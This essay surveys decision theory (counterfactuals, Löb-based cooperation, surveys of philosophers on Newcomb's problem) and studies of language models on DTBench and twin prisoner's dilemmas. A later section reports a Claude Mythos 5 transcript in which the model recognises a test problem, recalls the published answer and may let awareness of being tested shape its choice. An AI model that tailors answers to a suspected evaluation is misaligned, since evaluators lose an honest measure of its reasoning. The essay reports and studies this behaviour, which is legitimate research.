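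The agent could instead occasionally try each act at random. If it faces similar choices often enough and can't predict when it will experiment, it learns what each act leads to. But a random act may have different consequences from the same act done as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, but wouldn't hire a guard who steals by policy. Some experiments are also too dangerous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

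Logical induction is a better way to handle uncertainty about mathematical statements. It gives each statement a price, which serves as its probability, and revises the prices each day as a slow theorem prover proves new results. Levine explains that the prices must be good enough that no trader who calculates reasonably fast and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits by betting against them. An agent can use these prices to estimate what it or its opponent will do long before it has a proof, and then condition on its own acts as EDT recommends.

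### The troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that most of these repairs fail on, which the post *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading through the stream instead is worth 0, and having the bridge blown up is worth −10.

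The first case is an agent that does whatever it can prove has the best result. Suppose it has proved that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It would do so only if it had also proved that crossing yields something better, so PA would be inconsistent. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and crossing really would yield −10. So if PA can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent does not cross the bridge.

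An agent that acts only on proofs is understandably cautious, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to judge an inconsistency very unlikely and take the risk. But a version of the argument also works against an EDT agent with a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent were certain that crossing yields −10, only the rule could make it cross, so crossing would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent becomes certain that crossing is bad. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

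Random experiments don't help if the troll counts them as dumb reasons too. According to *Troll Bridge*, which leaves out the detailed proof, an agent that combines logical induction with random experiments may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on each trip, before it discovers the argument and stops crossing.

One reader thought the agent was being sensible, because to cross it would have to prove that crossing is a good idea. That would also prove that its logic is consistent, which would show that its logic is inconsistent. The reply compared this to chess. A player who thinks "I would have to be mad to make that move, so I'd play the rest of the game badly" can't find out whether the move is good. She has to work out what the move leads to before she can tell whether making it would be mad. The reply seems right about how to assess a move, though that alone doesn't get the agent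 across the bridge.

An agent that learns only from experience and proves nothing can cross easily if it starts out optimistic enough. An agent that reasons logically, but not too strictly, may also cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this worrying because tying an agent's beliefs more closely to logic improves them by every ordinary standard, yet here it makes the agent's decisions much worse.

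### Planning for the worst case

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, an agent keeps a set of hypotheses without having to assign them probabilities. It chooses the policy whose expected value is highest under the least favourable hypothesis. Because it compares policies directly, it doesn't have to condition on an act it is certain not to take. When it observes something, it records the value it would have received in the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices fit its original plan.

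Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working agent of this kind and reported their experiments in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the other box holds $10 or nothing. The agent took one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate. EDT has the same threshold for these prizes.

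Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box for the correct reason, unlike an EDT agent, which fails to model the causal structure of the problem. But they gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a formula for how the forecast depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn. That formula is the counterfactual, and a programmer who favoured CDT could instead have written a model that kept the forecast the same for every policy. An agent that planned for the worst case in that model would have taken both boxes.

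Planning for the worst case has drawbacks too. In another of their experiments, the better-paying of two slot machines could carry a small risk of a disastrous loss. When 99% of worlds had this danger, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible play was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a conventional learner that wrongly believed danger was rare. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a conventional learner with accurate beliefs. Two agents could agree on these figures and still disagree about how cautious to be.

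### Programs that prove each other cooperative

One of the most encouraging results in this area also depends on Löb's theorem. It concerns two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's source code. A simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate and no opponent can exploit them, but a CliqueBot defects against a program whose code differs from its own by a single space.

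*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barász, Christiano and colleagues, introduced a more tolerant program, FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must find a proof about the other before it cooperates. To see why, let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If PA can prove P, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P.

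FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true things about what programs do. Its weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that would have cooperated whatever FairBot did. Barász and colleagues then designed a program that improves on FairBot in this respect.

FairBot's search has no time limit, so nobody could run it as described. The mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, and two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough. In September 2026 Levine listed how high it has to be as an open problem. In *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, Duclaux and colleagues wrote computer-checked proofs of how nine programs of this sort play against one another and themselves. An automated system then reproved 40 of the 45 results. Other programs reach cooperation by running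 the opponent's code instead of proving things about it. In a small fraction of cases, each acts without running the other's code, so that the two don't simulate each other forever.

These results don't depend on which decision theory is correct. A CDT agent that has to submit a program for such a game has a good causal reason to submit FairBot, since the other program will read its code. The results also don't define logical counterfactuals. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents provability as a framework for counterfactual reasoning, but FairBot only checks what its opponent does, not what would have happened if FairBot itself had defected.

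Cooperation is harder when agents can't read each other's code. One item on Dai's list concerns a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose 90% are UDT agents, and the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects. The UDT agents average 1.8 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and average 2.8. Dai also asks how people, who have no source code to inspect, are supposed to work out whether their choices are logically connected to anybody else's.

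### Whether impossible suppositions have consequences

Philosophers call a counterfactual that begins from an impossibility a counterpossible, and Soares and Fallenstein use the same term in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Suppose 91 pupils line up in seven equal rows. It sounds true that if 91 had been prime, they couldn't have done so, but false that they would have turned into pigeons.

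The standard account evaluates a counterfactual by looking at the most similar possible situation in which its "if" clause is true, but there is no possible situation in which 91 is prime. Philosophers who keep to that account therefore hold that both sentences are trivially true and that the second only sounds false. On that view, logical counterfactuals can't guide a choice, because every option would lead to every outcome. Other philosophers extend the account to impossible situations. They then have to say which of these are most similar to ours, and so whether 7 × 13 is still 91 in the most similar situation where 91 is prime.

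Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* does not explicitly side with either camp, but it raises problems for FDT. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If suppositions in FDT work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. If they work differently, the agent has to give up some logical consequences of its beliefs. Its revised beliefs then violate the laws of probability, but the usual theorems about expected utility assume that beliefs obey those laws.

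Schwarz also asks how much else should change when we imagine FDT giving different advice about Newcomb's problem. If its advice about unrelated problems would change too, FDT might recommend taking one box because of the benefits of acting differently in those problems.

Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". That avoids the contradiction, but the agent still has to decide what else to change. A program facing its copy could suppose that it is the cooperative kind and leave the copy unchanged, or suppose that both are cooperative.

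Better reasoning tends to make it harder to work out what would have followed from a different choice. A weak reasoner that hasn't worked out what it will do can consider each of its options without contradicting anything it has proved. A stronger reasoner that has proved it will take the five can derive anything from the supposition that it takes the ten. The more it proves about its own choice, the fewer options it can assess by deriving their consequences. To assess the others, it needs a rule for which of its conclusions to set aside, and logic can't provide that rule because, in ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction.

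### A discovery or a choice

The right rule may be a mathematical truth that nobody has found yet. People have no trouble taking the $10, even when they know in advance that they will. Demski and Garrabrant consider the view that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them. They reply that this doesn't clear up the mystery, because real intelligent agents somehow make decisions, and formal theories have yet to capture how.

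Discovering what would have followed could settle much of the disagreement between CDT and FDT. Schwarz notes that on one popular formulation, CDT tells an agent to consider what would be the case if it chose each option. If a two-boxer would in fact have found a million by taking one box, this form of CDT would recommend taking one box, and FDT would be a special case of it. Schwarz thinks the natural answer in English is that she would have found whatever was already in the box.

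Demski and Garrabrant also explain why correct counterfactuals seem so easy to write down. Someone who describes the five-and-ten problem from outside can put in one agent, see what happens, and then put in another. She has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where the agent goes, and that division is most of what she needs to define the counterfactuals. An agent inside the world can't see any such gap. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic would fail and what else would then change.

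*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* develops the other possibility, that an agent has some freedom to choose its counterfactuals. It compares them to probabilities. The laws of probability don't determine how likely rain is, but they do require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1. Similarly, every reasonable set of counterfactuals might obey a few rules, and agents could differ beyond those. The most permissive version has one basic rule, which is that if the agent performs an act, what it thought would happen if it did so must actually happen. An agent can then still believe that it would cross the bridge safely even after proving that crossing ends badly, so the argument in *Troll Bridge* fails. An agent that takes both of Newcomb's boxes also obeys this rule.

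The essay ultimately rejects this permissive version. It argues that someone can guarantee winning money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, which EDT uses. This would favour EDT, except that EDT gets Troll Bridge wrong. The essay proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every real situation but may differ within a hypothetical one. An agent could then have both a conditional and a counterfactual expectation of 10 from crossing. While supposing that crossing provably ends badly, it could lower its conditional expectation but not its counterfactual one, and still cross. A proof that crossing ends badly would then no longer make crossing end badly, so Löb's theorem would not apply. As of 2021 this was a plan for a theory whose rules had not been worked out.

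Values may also play a part, since two other problems on Dai's list concern an agent's preferences. UDT assumes that what an agent wants doesn't depend on which person or copy it is, but people seem to want things for themselves in particular. UDT also treats different ways of reasoning about one's place among many observers as different preferences, and Dai is unsure whether that is correct or where such preferences would come from.

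A definition of logical counterfactuals probably has to lead the program to take the $10, since CDT, EDT and FDT are all meant to give that answer. Most people would also want it to lead the agent to cross the bridge. These tests rule out many definitions, but they don't determine how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, and making one-boxing or two-boxing a further test would assume the answer. Experience may not decide between the remaining definitions. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's game a thousand times. The contents of the box might depend on its choice, or they might be fixed beforehand and usually happen to match. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that experiment alone can't distinguish between hypotheses of this kind. Both predict the same record of full and empty boxes, and they differ only about what the agent would have found in each round if it had chosen the other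 way.

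## Whether informed people and capable AI models agree more

Even if no experiment can decide between the theories, opinions about them might converge as people learn more. Surveys of philosophers offer a rough check, because some philosophers know far more decision theory than others. Researchers have also begun to test large language models on Newcomb-like problems. These models vary widely in how well they reason about decision theory, and researchers can measure the differences.

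### Decision theorists and LessWrong users

In surveys in 2009 and 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. The essay *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares the 2009 answers with those from a 2012 survey of LessWrong, an internet forum closely associated with FDT and UDT. The 2020 figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and, for specialists, from the essay *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The last column counts only people who chose one of the two answers.

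| Group (number of people) | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 (217) | 18% | 16% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 (931) | 21% | 31% | 40% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 (31) | 26% | 61% | 30% |
| Philosophers, 2020 (1,071) | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 (48) | 21% | 73% | 22% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 (1,183) | 61% | 7% | 90% |

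The two PhilPapers surveys are not quite comparable. The 2020 survey covered many more departments, and its figures leave out 714 people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, whereas the 2009 figures include such people. In both years, specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes by a much wider margin than philosophers in general. LessWrong users favour one box by an even wider margin. In 2013, another survey of more than 1,000 of them again found about nine one-boxers for every two-boxer.

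Philosophers who know more decision theory are more likely to take two boxes, but this could be because people who find the causal argument compelling may be more drawn to the subject, or more likely to get a job in it, than people who think the answer is obviously one box. The surveys don't follow students through their training, so they can't separate this selection effect from the effect of learning. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, opinion shifted by less than 2 percentage points on most of the survey's questions. If training does change philosophers' minds about Newcomb's problem, it probably does so early in their careers.

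Selection may also explain some of the one-boxing on LessWrong. One reader commented that one-boxing had seemed obvious before they came across the forum's arguments for it, and suspected that the forum attracts people who think that way. LessWrong users have also mostly heard one side. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, nearly all the forum's posts on decision theory argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and two-boxers may have felt some social pressure. The essay suggests that graduate students in decision theory would probably move towards one-boxing if they read the work on programs that can inspect each other's code, but probably wouldn't go from preferring two-boxing by almost three to one to preferring one-boxing by nine to one.

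A poll that accompanied the essay suggests that hedging between the theories isn't the main reason for this majority, although hedging could produce a similar one. Of the LessWrong users who answered the poll, 77% were at least 80% confident in one-boxing, and more than half were at least 99% confident.

General outlook doesn't seem to explain the split between the two groups either. In the 2009 survey, two-boxers were somewhat more likely than one-boxers to be atheists and to think that the mind is physical. Both views are popular on LessWrong, where hardly anyone takes two boxes. The only philosophers who leaned towards one box in 2020 were specialists in aesthetics and in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, groups of only 14 and 17 people. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* suggests that these specialists think more like the general public, but notes that philosophers of gender, race and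 sexuality don't fit the pattern.

At least some people who take two boxes in Newcomb's problem seem to understand it. In the discussion under *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a reader proposed that people take two boxes because they think they can fool the predictor. Another replied that academic decision theorists know they can't, and take two boxes anyway. Joyce, for example, agrees that a CDT agent would want to turn itself into a one-boxer before the prediction, which would make no sense if he doubted the predictor's ability.

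A newcomer who wants to defer to people who have thought hard about the problem must therefore decide whom to trust. The one-boxer who wrote the essay on theists and undergraduates regards the philosophers' majority as a reason to re-examine the case for one box. The size of each majority can also be misleading. If many LessWrong users took their view from a few influential writers, or many decision theorists took theirs from their teachers, hundreds of matching answers may reflect only a handful of independent judgements.

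### How the question's wording changes the answer

*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises polls that Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected. Most groups outside philosophy were fairly evenly split but leaned towards one box, and the largest polls were the closest to even. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* mentions two of the older polls. In 1974, 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem chose one box, as did 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment.

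The same paper reports two new experiments with opposite results. Participants imagined being on a game show where the host offers them $1,000. A very reliable machine has already paid $1 million into their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse the offer. Refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused, but in the second, 61 of 92 accepted.

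The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the show. It also asked participants what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about correct predictions. The paper argues that many people take one box because they tacitly assume that their choice affects where the money is, and that the new questions made people less likely to assume this. If so, part of the public's preference for one box comes from a factual mistake, and better information would lead more people to take two.

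However, the questions may also have made errors seem more likely than they were, because they asked people to work out what happens when the machine is wrong, even though it had made two million predictions without an error. The two experiments also recruited people through different websites, and each excluded over 70% of its participants for failing comprehension or attention checks.

In a follow-up question, participants imagined waking up the next day having forgotten their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal theorist such as Joyce would hope to learn that she had refused the $1,000, since that would mean she almost certainly had a million in the bank. But 56 of the 61 people who accepted the $1,000 in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had accepted it. They agreed with most decision theorists about what to do, but apparently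 did not share the distinction between good news and good choices that causal theorists use to defend accepting the money.

### What DTBench measures

Surveys of people don't usually check how well each person understands the theories. DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests language models' understanding as well as their views. The 407 capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a certain situation, have agreed answers. The other 130 are attitude questions on which the theories disagree, such as whether to take one box or two.

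Oesterheld wrote most of the capability questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked every answer (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Many of the questions are about an agent that faces a near copy of itself or an accurate prediction of its behaviour. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, answered 98% of the questions correctly. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40%.

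A model that can identify what each theory recommends may still be poor at judging the arguments for it. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines DTBench's capability questions with two other tests. One, which makes up 60% of the index, compares a model's ratings of philosophical arguments with those of human experts. The other checks whether a model's stated opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that about 91 is the highest achievable score. The leading models could therefore identify what CDT and EDT recommend almost perfectly while still scoring well below the estimated maximum for conceptual reasoning in general.

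The index leaves out the attitude questions because they have no agreed answers. Some of them also depend on more than decision theory. In one, the respondent decides whether an AI assistant must warn Alice that her machine-learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but an evidentialist could also think that no warning is needed.

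### Better models side with CDT less often

Models that did better on DTBench's capability questions also tended to prefer EDT's answer to CDT's more often on its attitude questions. The correlation across all models was 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's, and the OpenAI figure falls to 0.44 if a measure of general ability replaces the DTBench score. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowers the overall correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

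This could happen without any model changing its view. Imagine that every model prefers EDT's answer 80% of the time when it understands the question and picks at random between the two answers when it doesn't. A model that understands half the questions will side with EDT on

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

of them, and a model that understands all of them will do so on 80%. The weaker model looks less evidentialist only because it is more often confused.

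The developers tested this explanation by comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. If confusion were the full explanation, a model's general capability wouldn't help predict its attitude after accounting for how well it understood that scenario. But general capability still helped. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a few questions can't measure exactly how well a model understands a scenario.

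Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides being better at decision theory. For Anthropic's flagship models, the correlation between attitude and release date is 0.97 as well. Anything else that changed steadily across Claude models, such as their training data or the character Anthropic trained them to have, would fit the trend equally well.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, avoids part of this problem. Anthropic varied how much each model reasoned before it answered. With more reasoning, models did better on the capability questions and also agreed with EDT more often. Training was the same at every setting, so it can't explain the change. The change could reflect real insight, but a model that reasons for longer also has more chance to recognise a famous problem and recall what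 people have written about it. DTBench's developers found no clear pattern of this kind in the most recent models, which already do so well on the capability questions that extra reasoning hardly improves their scores.

### Whether the models prefer EDT or FDT

Agreeing with EDT on DTBench doesn't necessarily make a model an evidentialist, because FDT and UDT give the same answer as EDT to most of the attitude questions. XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are among the few exceptions. The benchmark has hardly any problems like the smoking lesion, because many evidentialists deny that EDT tells people to abstain from smoking.

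Models asked directly which theory is correct don't usually name EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports a test in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT all 100 times. Anthropic looked at 102 attitude transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. These figures rely on Mythos 5's own understanding of FDT, because Anthropic had no expert labels for what the theory recommends.

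The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 fits the pattern less well. DTBench identifies 17 questions on which the model didn't consistently give EDT's answer, excluding those that depend on more than decision theory. It counts FDT as agreeing with EDT on 13 of the 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the model's departures from EDT.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, tested seven chatbots on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate probability puzzle.) All seven took one box. Six answered the smoking question, and all six said they would smoke, though Kimi K2.5 was not very confident. FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence.

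Before it asked about smoking, the test had reduced the million dollars to $1,001, and only DeepSeek and Kimi had switched to two boxes. The essay treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. That seems wrong if the predictor is 99% accurate, as DeepSeek assumed in its calculation:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

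With the new prize, even EDT recommends taking both boxes, and FDT gives the same totals. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated roughly the same totals as DeepSeek but still took one box, so it was not following any of these theories consistently. It may have learned that one-boxing is the answer to Newcomb's problem without applying the reasoning behind that answer to the new prize.

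### Recalling the literature and guessing the expected answer

Language models learn from human writing, including the arguments for each theory. A model could side with FDT because it found those arguments convincing, or because the people who discuss such problems online tend to favour FDT. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 refuses to pay in a version of XOR blackmail. It gives the sensible reason that paying would change only the evidence about the bad outcome, not the outcome itself. But it also recognises the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalls that they argue for refusing, and predicts that this is the expected answer. Anthropic notes that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

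Other companies' models may not provide independent evidence. Some developers may train their models partly on Claude's output, which could pass on Claude's attitudes. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* suggests that human raters might also have rewarded answers that sounded thoughtful and cooperative. Models could therefore agree without judging that one theory has better arguments than another.

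Claude Fable 5 seems to defer to what it thinks others believe. In another informal test, it took two boxes under the standard wording of Newcomb's problem, but one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. The two-box answer is hard to reconcile with naming FDT every time someone asks which theory is correct, because FDT recommends one box. The two tests used different prompts, and perhaps a question that resembles a survey of philosophers leads the model to answer as philosophers do.

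One of DTBench's attitude questions is whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT, given that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in the 2013 LessWrong survey. In one run, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 chose EDT, reasoning that a large majority among people who had thought carefully about the question was some evidence for their view. It chose CDT in about 12% of roughly 1,000 attempts, and in just over half of those it made a hostile remark about LessWrong. Much of its reasoning was therefore about whose opinion to trust.

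### Prisoner's dilemmas between similar models

Models' choices in a game can differ from their stated views about a theory. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made every decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and the other eight models defected essentially every time.

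Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten decisions, but went back to always defecting as similarity rose further.

The six models' written reasoning often resembles EDT. Many treat the similarity score as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, then calculate which choice would earn them more. They rarely mention concern for the other player. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the instructions said that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Some models also cooperated much less when the same information was phrased in terms of differences instead of similarities,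 though an agent applying EDT carefully wouldn't change its choice because of the wording alone.

### Training a model to defect against its copies

Some researchers have suggested that training models alongside one another is what draws them towards EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which such training did the opposite. It used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against another copy of itself under various descriptions, such as two market stalls that each decide whether to cut their prices. The points were:

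| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Each description produced a group of 16 answers. The grade for an answer was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and training reinforced answers that did better than the group's average. Suppose that eight of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and a defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors:

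Cooperator: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07

Defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. This happens in any group with both kinds of answer, even though groups with more cooperating members earn more points. Like CDT, the grading compares what each answer earns while treating the other choices as fixed. A trainer who compared whole groups instead would reward cooperation, because a group's average score is the share of its members that cooperate.

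The training also changed Kimi's opinions about questions it had not practised. Over 1,000 attempts, it named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy is irrational; afterwards, it said so in 18 of 20 attempts. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it still answered no in all 20. Mentioning LessWrong seemed to bring back the arguments for cooperating.

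This training rewarded defection, and Kimi came to endorse CDT, which recommends defecting, without being given any new argument for it. So a model's opinion can change for reasons unrelated to whether the theory is right, and other kinds of training could presumably push it towards EDT or FDT. The experiment doesn't show how much this matters in practice. Companies are unlikely to train their models on exact copies of this game, the pressure may be much weaker in more realistic settings, and later training might reverse the effect.

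### What trial and error can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had already proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that some learning programs can learn to two-box. These programs estimate each act's reward and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor can't foresee individual choices, but it knows the probability *p* that the learner takes only the opaque box, and it puts the 10 in that box with probability *p*.

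One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Average reward: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy. It earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. But whatever its current habits, the learner finds from experience that taking both boxes pays 5 more. If it keeps trying both acts, it can settle only on always taking both. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that still looks best to whoever follows it. In some problems it never settles. A learner that stops experimenting could get stuck on taking one box, because it would no longer find out what taking both pays.

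In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor forecasts each choice with a fixed accuracy. The learner earns far more in rounds when it takes one box, so it learns to take one box. Both learners repeat whichever choice has earned the most, without considering causation. Whether that choice matches CDT's advice depends on whether the prediction follows the learner's individual choices or only its general habits.

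Bell and colleagues think real situations can partly resemble the first version. Suppose a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on random days, while other drivers don't know which to expect. Careful driving may look better because it prevents accidents and takes little extra time. Once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, and careful driving then works less well than it did in the trial. Bell and colleagues' proofs are about fairly simple learners, though, and don't predict what a language model will come to believe.

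### Correlation and correctness

The trend among models could still be some evidence about which theory is correct, if there is a correct one. How much it counts depends on how likely the same trend would be if the favoured theory were wrong. Suppose someone starts out thinking that one-boxing is as likely to be right as not. She believes there was a 90% chance that capable models would favour it if it were right, but also an 80% chance that they would favour it if it were wrong, because of the text they learned from. After hearing about the trend, her probability that one-boxing is right should be

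(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

If she put the second chance at 20% instead, the result would be about 0.82. The same reasoning applies to the decision theorists who favour two boxes. How strongly their view supports two-boxing depends on how likely specialists would be to favour it even if it were a mistake, given who enters the field and what they learn there.

Kimi's change of opinion and Fable 5's sensitivity to wording are reasons not to set the second probability very low. Researchers could learn more by training models on text that never discusses Newcomb-like problems, explaining what each theory recommends without saying who supports it, and seeing which theory the models prefer as their reasoning improves. If the better reasoners still moved towards the same theory, it would be much harder to argue that they were only repeating what they had read.
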